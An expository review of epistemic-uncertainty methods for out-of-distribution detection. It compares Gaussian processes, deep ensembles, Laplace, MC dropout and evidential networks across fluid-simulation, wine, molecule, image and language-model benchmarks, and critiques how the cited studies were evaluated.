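Training a classifier on wheat photographs leaves its output on rye and on random pixels largely undetermined. Many functions fit the training data equally well but give different outputs elsewhere, and epistemic-uncertainty methods use the size of those differences as a score. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a paper on a software library of that name, give the usual reasoning that an input from a distribution absent from the training data is the clearest case of ignorance. By this reasoning, rye and noise should both score higher than wheat.

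### How the methods produce a score

The networks in a deep ensemble start training from different random weights. In classification, mutual information measures their disagreement. In regression, where network $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$, the epistemic score is the variance of those means:

$$u_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x) - \bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2$$

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout approximates an ensemble with less compute by switching off random units of a single network. Neither method trains the predictions to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so they disagree only as much as the underlying functions happen to differ.

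A Gaussian process starts from a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the function values at two inputs are expected to agree. Its score is the variance that remains after training:

$$u_{\text{GP}}(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here $k_*$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input, $K$ contains those between pairs of training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The labels don't appear in the formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the score depends only on where the training inputs lie. For images and other large inputs, researchers usually apply the Gaussian process to a network's features.

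The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. If it covers only the last layer, the score for a linear output is $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector fed to that layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the layer's weights. Doubling the feature vector quadruples the score, and a feature vector near zero gives a score near zero.

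An evidential network needs only one pass. For regression it outputs a prediction and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which it computes both kinds of uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $\nu$ acts like a count of the observations behind the prediction. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, explain why data cannot determine it. Networks with different values of $\nu$ can predict exactly the same distribution of outcomes and therefore fit the training data equally well. For example, when $\nu = 1$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty are both 1. Changing $\nu$ to 9 and $\beta$ to 1.8 leaves the predicted distribution unchanged, but the parts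 become 1.8 and 0.2.

An extra training term, which penalises large $\nu$ in proportion to the prediction error, therefore determines the split. This term lowers $\nu$ wherever outcomes are noisy, even if the model has plenty of data there. Training sets no target for $\nu$ on random pixels, so the network's output there is as arbitrary as a classifier's logits.

### Saturation

The most common kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), depends only on the distance $r$ between two inputs and a length scale $\ell$:

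$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

With one training point and no label noise, the variance becomes

$$u_{\text{GP}}(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

It is 0.632 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.9999 at $3\ell$. Beyond about $4.2\ell$, it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so any two inputs past that distance tie, even if one is a hundred times farther away. If all rye and noise inputs lie that far out, the AUROC of noise over rye is 0.5.

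Suppose a wheat image, a rye image and a noise image lie at distances of 2, 4 and 8 from the training point:

| Length scale | Wheat | Rye | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.221 | 0.632 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.473 |

A detector with a length scale of 1 can still separate wheat from the rest, though by a narrow margin. Saturation does not harm detection as long as ID inputs stay below the plateau, and it only removes the order between the OOD classes. A longer length scale restores that order, but each training point then lowers the uncertainty over a larger region, including gaps in the training data.

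Whether a Gaussian process's variance saturates depends on its kernel. With a linear kernel, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the origin. In Wizgall and colleagues' comparison of methods, the Gaussian process uses the sum of a linear kernel and one that saturates, so very distant inputs do not all get the same variance.

### Vortices, Couette flow and random values

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested five methods on a network that replaces the most computationally intensive part of a fluid simulation. An autoencoder compresses a block of flow velocities into a latent space of 256 numbers, where a recurrent network predicts the next time step. If the network's uncertainty is high, the program could return to the slow molecular simulation.

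The training data comes from a Kármán vortex street, the trail of swirls behind a cylinder in a stream. Ebert and colleagues held back some of it as ID test data and ranked three OOD sets by severity in advance. The mildest contains the same flow far behind the cylinder, where the swirls have weakened. The next is Couette flow, the steady motion between two parallel plates, in which velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other. It is a different physical process with a simpler structure than the training data. The most severe consists of random values in a similar numerical range. In the terms used for images, the weakened swirls are structurally similar inputs and the random values are pure noise.

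The table gives the AUROC of each OOD set against held-out vortex flow.

| Model | Method | Weakened vortices | Couette flow | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| | MC dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| | Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| With recurrent network | Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
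| | Deep ensemble | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| | Evidential | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The Gaussian process detects all three sets almost perfectly but doesn't rank them in the intended order. Random values score above the weakened vortices but below Couette flow. The process measures distance in the autoencoder's latent space, where a simple, well-organised pattern can be farther from the training data than noise is. Couette samples form a group far from the training data in this space, while the autoencoder apparently maps random values closer to the vortices, perhaps because its filters average out much of the randomness.

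The reversal doesn't affect detection, since the program would reject both inputs. It matters if an engineer reads the score as a measure of how severe the problem is. Ebert and colleagues suggest that Couette flow may be simple enough for the network to handle well. If so, the process would send the unfamiliar flow that is easiest for the network back to the slow simulation. This remains a guess, because the paper gives prediction errors only for held-out vortex flow.

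Laplace gave the opposite result on Couette flow, with an AUROC of 0.004 (about 0.04 in the accompanying text). This means it assigned Couette flow lower uncertainty than nearly every sample of the flow the network was trained on. Ebert and colleagues applied Laplace to at most 30 weights of the last layer. If a steady flow produces small activations there, the formula gives it low uncertainty for that reason alone, much as a Mahalanobis detector misses black images because their feature vectors are short.

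Two of the other weak results also have simple explanations. MC dropout switched off each unit with a probability of only 0.001, to protect accuracy, so its passes hardly differed. The ensemble failed in the full model because Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the latent space of a single autoencoder, then paired them with different autoencoders. Two autoencoders can encode the same flow in unrelated ways, so in most pairs the recurrent network received codes unlike those it was trained on. The pairs' predictions therefore differed even on familiar flow, and the score no longer reflected a lack of data.

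### How far to trust the flow results

Ebert and colleagues chose the kernel and its settings partly because they separated the OOD test data most clearly. The main change from their first setting was a different length scale, which made the scores less saturated. The Gaussian process's near-perfect AUROCs are therefore what it can reach when someone already knows the OOD inputs, as with ODIN's tuning on noise. The tuning is a weaker explanation for the position of Couette flow, because noise still ranked below Couette flow afterwards.

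The study also has only five runs per data set. Comparing five ID runs with five OOD runs gives 25 pairs, so an AUROC could only be a multiple of 0.04, or of 0.02 with ties. Values such as 0.998 must come from pooling many samples within each run, and samples from one simulation resemble each other. A detector that rejects all five independent OOD runs could still miss as many as 45% of such runs in general. The gap between 0.998 and 0.952 is therefore no reason to prefer the Gaussian process to the ensemble.

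For calibration, the study reports Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome, so lower is better. Ebert and colleagues rescale the uncertainty to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability. The outcome appears to be whether the uncertainty exceeds the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the ID scores. For Couette flow with the autoencoder alone, this gives:

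| Method | AUROC | Brier, 25th | Brier, 50th | Brier, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 0.361 | 0.238 | 0.117 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.000 | 0.365 | 0.242 | 0.122 |
| Evidential | 0.718 | 0.287 | 0.178 | 0.123 |
| MC dropout | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.369 | 0.172 |
| Laplace | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.141 | 0.110 |

Laplace has the best Brier score at every percentile, although it ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Testing Laplace's score against an outcome defined by that same score cannot show that it is wrong. A calibration test for OOD detection has to use each input's true origin as the outcome.

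### Red and white wine at the same distance

A Gaussian process detects distant inputs almost by definition. Wizgall and colleagues tested how much of its advantage remains when distance no longer helps. They trained 17 methods on white wines, each described by eleven real chemical measurements. They generated the target values from known random processes, which let them calculate how uncertain a well-informed model should be. Each method then scored 1,500 held-out white wines and 1,500 red wines.

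Red wines differ so much in composition that the plain Mahalanobis distance on the eleven measurements separated them with an AUROC of 0.982, and no uncertainty method did better.

Wizgall and colleagues then matched the red and white test wines by their Mahalanobis distance from the white training wines. They sorted all the test wines into 20 groups by this distance and kept equal numbers of red and white in each group. This left an average of 134 wines of each colour, mostly unusual whites and the most white-like reds.

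| Score | All wines | Matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Ensemble on subsamples | 0.960 | 0.639 |
| MC dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Evidential | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The best score among the uncertainty methods falls from 0.979 to 0.666. The deep ensemble rises from sixth place to first, while the Gaussian process drops from first to fifth. A classifier trained on examples of both colours can still easily separate red wines from white, so the measurements still contain the difference. The matched reds combine ordinary values in ways that white wines rarely do. The ensemble members' predictions differ more on these combinations, but SNGP's uncertainty hardly changes.

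In the cases where Wizgall and colleagues could calculate the true uncertainty exactly, it was higher for the matched reds. A low AUROC here is therefore a real failure, and the Gaussian process can't be defended on the grounds that matched wines are equally far from the data and so deserve equal uncertainty. But the ensemble's lead doesn't make it the better estimator overall, because within white wine SNGP followed the true uncertainty much more closely.

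This test separates distance from difference in kind, which pure noise and structurally similar inputs usually mix. Noise tends to be both far away and different in kind, so a detector can reject it by distance alone. Matching inputs by distance shows whether the detector responds to anything else, and this would also work for rye and wheat in a feature space. The evidence so far comes from one pair of data sets with few features, and the matching selects the least typical whites. Over 15 repetitions, the ensemble's 95% interval was 0.645 to 0.687, so its lead over the Gaussian process is unlikely to be chance.

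### Molecules on new scaffolds

The evidential network did no better than chance on the full set of red wines. A result from chemistry looks similar. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained evidential networks to predict how strongly molecules inhibit an enzyme. They then tested whether they could use the networks' uncertainty to detect molecules with a different scaffold, the core of rings and links to which the other atoms attach. These molecules are structurally similar OOD inputs because they share the same chemistry and laboratory assay but have a new core.

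| Enzyme | Evidential | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| BACE | 0.445 | 0.675 |
| CDK2 | 0.603 | 0.551 |

For BACE, an enzyme that drug researchers have targeted against Alzheimer's disease, the evidential network gave slightly lower uncertainty for the new scaffolds than for the ID molecules. Gruich and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which many ID molecules belong to families whose members look alike but differ widely in strength, making the network's predictions for them uncertain. The new scaffolds form more uniform families. If they are right, the epistemic score reflects how variable the outcomes are, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and the extra training term would produce this effect.

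The BACE test set has 152 ID molecules, and if the OOD set is about as large, the standard error near 0.5 is 0.033, so 0.445 is within the range of chance. The OOD set may also contain training molecules. Gruich and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the molecules and took the OOD molecules from a separate scaffold split of the same data set. In describing the test, they don't mention removing molecules that appear in both. Without that step, about four in five "OOD" molecules would have been in the training data, and low uncertainty on them would be correct. MC dropout's 0.675 fits poorly with this explanation, since MC dropout should also be less uncertain about molecules seen in training. The result is only a weak warning about evidential scores until someone repeats it with a clean split.

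### Near and far images

Hofman and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 23 methods on image classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with three training runs each. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images from iNaturalist and Textures. The benchmark has no noise class. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods. The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a range of probabilities for each class and measures how wide the ranges are.

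| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| MC dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
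| Evidential | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

An ensemble of several networks detects out-of-distribution images modestly better than a single network, but requires several times as much training. On ImageNet, it gains 0.041 on far images and only 0.006 on near ones. On CIFAR-10, the gain is larger on near images, so neither kind consistently benefits more. The evidential network does worse than a single ordinary network in all four columns.

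SNGP, which is designed to be distance-aware, also scores below the single network in every comparison, although it was among the best methods at detecting red wine. DDU, which uses feature density, does better than the single network on far-OOD images for ImageNet and much worse on near-OOD ones. SSB-hard contains objects from the known classes, which lowers every near-OOD score for ImageNet and may also affect the ranking.

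How disagreement is measured can matter more than the method used to estimate uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues repeated the tests with a measure that counts only disagreement about the most probable class. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives wheat variety A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The mutual information is 0.063 because the predictions differ, but the alternative measure is zero because A is the most probable class for both members. On CIFAR-100, switching to this measure lowered the deep ensemble's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.799 and SNGP's from 0.847 to 0.563. The measure damages detection directly because it ties ID and OOD inputs at the bottom of the scale, whereas a saturated kernel produces ties at the top.

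### Does more training data weaken the score?

Li and colleagues object to any use of epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which function is right, so it shrinks as the ID data grows, even for inputs that are still OOD. A model trained on enough wheat photographs could become certain of its answer for a photograph of rye, even though rye is OOD.

A model with a single weight shows how this can happen. Let $y = wx$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and let the weight $w$ have a variance of 1 before training. If all $n$ training inputs are 1 or −1, the epistemic score is

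$$u(x) = \frac{x^2}{1+n}$$

An input at $x = 100$ is far outside the training data. Its score falls from 100 after 99 examples to 0.01 after 999,999, even though none of the added examples are near it. The model assumes that one straight line holds everywhere, so learning the slope in one region reduces uncertainty everywhere else.

In this example, however, detection doesn't get worse. The score of a typical ID input, at $x = 1$, falls just as fast, from 0.01 to 0.000001. The distant input still scores 10,000 times higher, so the AUROC stays at 1, and a threshold set from current ID data still rejects it. Only a threshold kept from the smaller training set would fail. The objection therefore holds only if uncertainty on OOD inputs falls to the level of ID inputs. This can happen when the score approximates a very small quantity. For example, an ensemble of six networks estimates disagreement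 from six predictions, so chance differences between training runs could hide the small remaining gap between ID and OOD scores.

The best reply is that the uncertainty need not shrink at all where data is missing. It depends on what the model assumes about unseen regions. Take a Gaussian process on a line with the exponential kernel $k = \exp(-r/\ell)$ and no label noise. At a distance $r$ beyond the last training point, its variance is

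$$u(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{2r}{\ell}\right)$$

At a distance of one length scale, this is 0.865 whether ten or ten million training points precede the last one. Nothing in the model implies that a pattern inside the training data continues outside it, so more ID data cannot eliminate the uncertainty there.

This answers the claim that epistemic uncertainty must vanish, but it makes detection depend on the distance again. If a network maps rye and wheat to the same features, a Gaussian process on those features has plenty of training data where the rye lands, and its uncertainty there shrinks just as Li and colleagues say. The matched wines are a milder case, in which the inputs differ but the distance barely reflects the difference. The argument applies most strongly to similar inputs and does not apply to noise that stays far away in feature space. None of the OOD tests above varied the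 amount of ID data, so it is still unknown whether the gap between ID and similar inputs closes in real networks as the training set grows.

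## Similar and noise inputs for language models

Large language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to name anything outside their training distribution. Text systems built for a single task are easier to test. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to sort customers' messages by intent, such as reporting a lost card or checking a balance. New messages with those intents are in-distribution. Structurally similar inputs include fluent messages with an intent missing from the training data, such as opening an account for a child, and fluent text on another topic, such as a recipe. Noise inputs are random characters or random tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text).

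| Input | Vocabulary | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out messages | Same as in training | Intact | Intact, with a known intent |
| Unseen intent or other topic | Partly shared | Intact | Intact, but outside the task |
| Shuffled words | Same as in the original message | Mostly lost | Partly lost |
| Random tokens | Real tokens in unnatural proportions | None | None |
| Random characters | Few real words, if any | None | None |

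According to *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), researchers obtain OOD sentences for training detectors by sampling a large corpus, generating sentences with a language model, or filtering candidates by similarity. The same methods could produce a test set, as long as the detector was not trained on those sentences.

Shuffling the words in a text is the counterpart of permuting the pixels in an image. "Card my lost I" is still clearly a report of a lost card, so a classifier that labels it correctly has arguably made no mistake. Shuffling "the bank sued the customer" loses more meaning, because the reader can no longer tell who sued whom. Researchers should therefore report results on shuffled text separately from results on random tokens.

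Preprocessing can also change text noise. Converting random tokens to text and back can merge neighbouring fragments into different tokens, so the model may not receive the tokens that the tester sampled.

### What counts as in-distribution for a large model

A recipe is OOD for the bank's classifier, but hardly for a general language model. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear what OOD means for such models, because their training sets are vast, seemingly all-encompassing and often undisclosed. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that developers also train these models in several phases on different data, so there is no single training distribution.

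One response is to estimate how familiar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity for this:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a uniform choice among ten tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training corpus is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that corpus. This supports using perplexity as a substitute when the training data is unavailable. But a test that uses perplexity to define which inputs are OOD cannot also be used to evaluate perplexity as an OOD detector.

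*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses English Wikipedia as a stand-in for undisclosed training data and counts how often it supports each possible answer to a question. Two public training corpora gave similar frequencies. These frequencies help estimate how uncertain an answer should be, but they don't separate ID from OOD questions.

Other evaluators define a narrower training distribution themselves. Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a small language model, to distinguish simple sentences from complex ones. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell from 0.83 to 0.68 and 0.67 when they tested it on encyclopedia articles and simplified news. They measured whether uncertainty predicted wrong labels, which is a different task from recognising the new sources. Fine-tuning also leaves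 the original training in place, and multilingual BERT was first trained on Wikipedia, which supplies the complex sentences in one of the supposedly new test sets.

A synthetic task gives the tester more control. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote the coordinates of 30 labelled points into a prompt and asked models to classify another point. The labelled points formed two interlocking half-circles with a radius of 1, and the OOD points lay up to about 2.2 units beyond them. In the main text, they report that epistemic uncertainty rose with distance in the larger models while aleatoric uncertainty stayed mostly fixed. They report the reverse in an appendix, so the experiment doesn't establish which kind of uncertainty responds to distance.

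### Turning to images instead

Vashurin and colleagues study uncertainty in language models, but they test OOD detection on image classifiers because the training set for those is known. They trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Their OOD set was ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. They hid part of each image and generated five alternative completions of the hidden part. This let them divide aleatoric uncertainty into a part that the missing content would resolve and a residual part.

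With the smallest masks, the AUROC was nearly the same for epistemic uncertainty (0.856) and residual aleatoric uncertainty (0.861). With the largest masks, it was 0.640 for epistemic and 0.459 for residual aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty had a clear advantage only when the masks covered the whole box around each known object, which also makes the ID images hard to recognise. Vashurin and colleagues describe the test as closer to separating near-OOD from far-OOD inputs, since a masked photograph is already unusual for these networks.

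ImageNet-R mostly changes how known classes look, so the test has neither unknown classes nor noise. Applying its result to language models also requires assuming that the models in an ensemble disagree for similar reasons whether they are image classifiers or language models.

### A question corrupted in steps

Chung and colleagues also ran a graded test on real language. Each prompt contained ten solved multiple-choice questions about word meanings, followed by a new one. They made the new question progressively noisier while preserving its meaning:

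| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Which of the following is/are types of debris? |
| 1 | Among the options, which one(s) classify as types of debris? |
| 2 | Among the options, which !one(s) classify as types of de@bris? |
| 3 | As level 2, but with four stray symbols, two of them inside "debris" |

The options are "leg of lamb", "sexton", "shopper" and "slack", and the correct answer is always "slack", a word for coal waste.

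The next table gives the rank correlation between the level and each uncertainty score. Total entropy uses the model's answer probabilities directly. Semantic entropy first groups sampled answers by meaning, so two wordings of one answer count as the same. UQ_ICL is an earlier method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The last two columns show scores that are meant to measure only aleatoric uncertainty. Both add activations that represent the task to the model's hidden state and compute the entropy of the resulting prediction. The function vector averages these activations over many prompts, while the self-function vector, the new method, uses only the current prompt.

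| Model | Total entropy | Semantic entropy | UQ_ICL | Function vector | Self-function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.213 | 0.288 | 0.310 | 0.184 | 0.148 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.115 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.089 | 0.076 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.295 | 0.089 | 0.110 | 0.294 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.039 | 0.557 | 0.457 | −0.021 | −0.021 |

Chung and colleagues count a correlation near zero as success for an aleatoric measure, because stray symbols in a question do not make its correct answer more ambiguous. A high correlation would be the goal for someone who wants to detect corrupted questions.

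The measure must also respond to real ambiguity, because a score that never changed would have no correlation with the corruption level either. Chung and colleagues tested this by giving some of the solved examples wrong labels. On LLaMA2-70B, the self-function vector had a correlation of 0.798 with the share of wrong labels and only 0.026 with the corruption level. On LLaMA2-7B, the correlations were 0.167 and 0.148, so the method hardly distinguished the two kinds of change.

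The two highest correlations in the table, 0.557 for semantic entropy and 0.457 for UQ_ICL, both on Mistral-7B, need checking. Chung and colleagues report the same values for these methods and this model in the wrong-label experiment, so one pair may be a copying error. No other correlation exceeds 0.310, whereas a score that perfectly separated four equally large levels would reach about 0.97.

These low correlations are not necessarily failures. If a model can still process "de@bris" as "debris", the question is effectively unchanged, and there is little reason for the model's uncertainty to rise. Among the LLaMA2 models, total entropy responded less to corruption as model size increased, which would be consistent with larger models handling damaged text better. The experiment tests corruption rather than unfamiliar content, since the subject remains familiar at every level, and even level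 3 text is far from random characters.

### Three scores on fluent unfamiliar text

Hofmann and colleagues tested structurally similar text more directly. They used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and gave it articles from other news outlets, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. Perplexity and entropy measure uncertainty about the model's summary. The Mahalanobis distance compares the average representation of the input's tokens with the training average. AP-OOD, their own method, avoids a simple average. The table gives AUROCs for these methods.

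| OOD source | Perplexity | Entropy | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.417 | 0.598 | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| Newsroom (38 publications) | 0.529 | 0.769 | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| Reddit | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Dialogues | 0.779 | 0.871 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

All four scores detected other news less well than Reddit posts or dialogues. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity performed worse than chance, so the model was usually more confident in its summaries of these articles than in those of BBC news. Yet at the 95% threshold, perplexity accepted only 77.8% of them, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92.2%. Perplexity's two results imply that the model was very uncertain about roughly a fifth of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, while the accepted ones had higher perplexity than only about a quarter of the ID summaries on average.

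Summarisation models are known to output memorised sentences, which may explain the unusual confidence. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Such a sentence can have a very low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary.

The Mahalanobis distance is weak partly because it compares averages over tokens. In a toy example, every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the texts. AP-OOD learns which tokens to weight more heavily before combining them, which preserves differences that averaging removes.

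The ranking of the simpler scores changed with the task. For a model that translates English into French, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.723 over eight OOD sets, compared with 0.715 for the Mahalanobis distance on the output and 0.691 for entropy. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the change to aleatoric uncertainty. An article has more valid summaries than a sentence has valid translations, so uncertainty about a translation is more likely to indicate a problem. Perplexity's AUROC still ranged from 0.451 on legal texts to 0.913 on subtitles.

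Distances also require enough training examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* notes that the Mahalanobis distance works well when the data set is large enough. Ten messages for each of 15 intents, for example, give only 150 examples. If each has 768 features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined without some correction.

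Answer entropy has a different weakness. It can be high just because a question has several correct answers. Tomov and colleagues asked for one component of the fire triangle. From Wikipedia counts, they estimated the correct probabilities of heat, fuel and oxygen as 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. A model that reproduced these exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, but its entropy would be 1.1 nats, about the maximum for three answers. On questions with a single correct answer, semantic entropy correctly ranked pairs of questions by their true epistemic uncertainty 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, but on ambiguous questions it was close to chance.

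Missing information also raises answer entropy. Vashurin and colleagues took ordinary passages and deleted the sentences that answered a question. Total entropy distinguished the edited passages from the intact ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. A detector based on answer entropy would therefore tend to reject fluent passages that lack the answer, whether or not their topic is familiar.

The wording of an answer may also be a poor warning that a question is OOD. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a model trained on Classical Chinese texts expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to ID questions and 3.5% of its answers to OOD questions. None of the models compared, including English and Japanese ones, did so significantly more often for OOD questions.

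### What is known about random tokens

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests these scores on held-out text, fluent unfamiliar text and random tokens together. Some likely results can be inferred from how the scores work, and a few experiments cover part of the comparison.

The strongest prediction is that input perplexity should detect long random-token strings almost perfectly, however well the model fits their distribution. The entropy bound for image noise applies here too. If a tester draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000, every model must have an average negative log-likelihood of at least $\log 128{,}000 \approx 11.8$ nats per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 on ordinary text averages 2.3 nats per token on that text.

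Shuffled words have a weaker guarantee. Twenty different words have $20!$ possible orders, so a random order adds at least $\log(20!)/20 \approx 2.1$ nats per word, however well the model predicts which words occur. This bound alone does not ensure that shuffled text scores above ordinary text. It also does not apply to the perplexity scores of Hofmann and colleagues, which measure the output. A summarisation model could respond to random tokens with a stock sentence that has low perplexity.

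*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) measured next-token entropy after random characters, nonsense syllables and real text. For three large transformers, average entropy was slightly higher after random characters than after real text, as out-of-distribution detection requires. But Hryszko averaged over about 500 tokens that each model generated, so most of the context was the model's own output. The reported values also imply an entropy of roughly 8 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among about 3,000 tokens. That is implausibly high for these models, so the size of the difference is unreliable.

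*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) is closer to the case of shuffled words. It reports how far a model's next-token distribution shifts as more character or word noise is added to the input. A large shift shows that the noise affected the prediction, but not that the model became less certain, because the distribution can shift from one confident prediction to another.

The outcome is harder to predict for representation distance. Averaging token representations over a long random string may give nearly the same result for every string, much as averaging uniform pixel noise gives grey. A Mahalanobis detector would then accept or reject almost all such strings, depending on where that common average lies. Shuffled words are a harder case because shuffling changes the average only if token representations depend on word order. Transformer representations do, but nobody appears to have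 measured whether the dependence is strong enough for reliable detection.

Answer entropy could fail on noise for the opposite reason it fails on ambiguous questions. If a model receives random characters and replies in all ten samples that it cannot understand the message, the replies share one meaning and their semantic entropy is zero. A detector that uses this score would accept the input as familiar. If the model instead behaved less sensibly, inventing five different answers and giving each twice, the entropy would be higher, at $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ nats.
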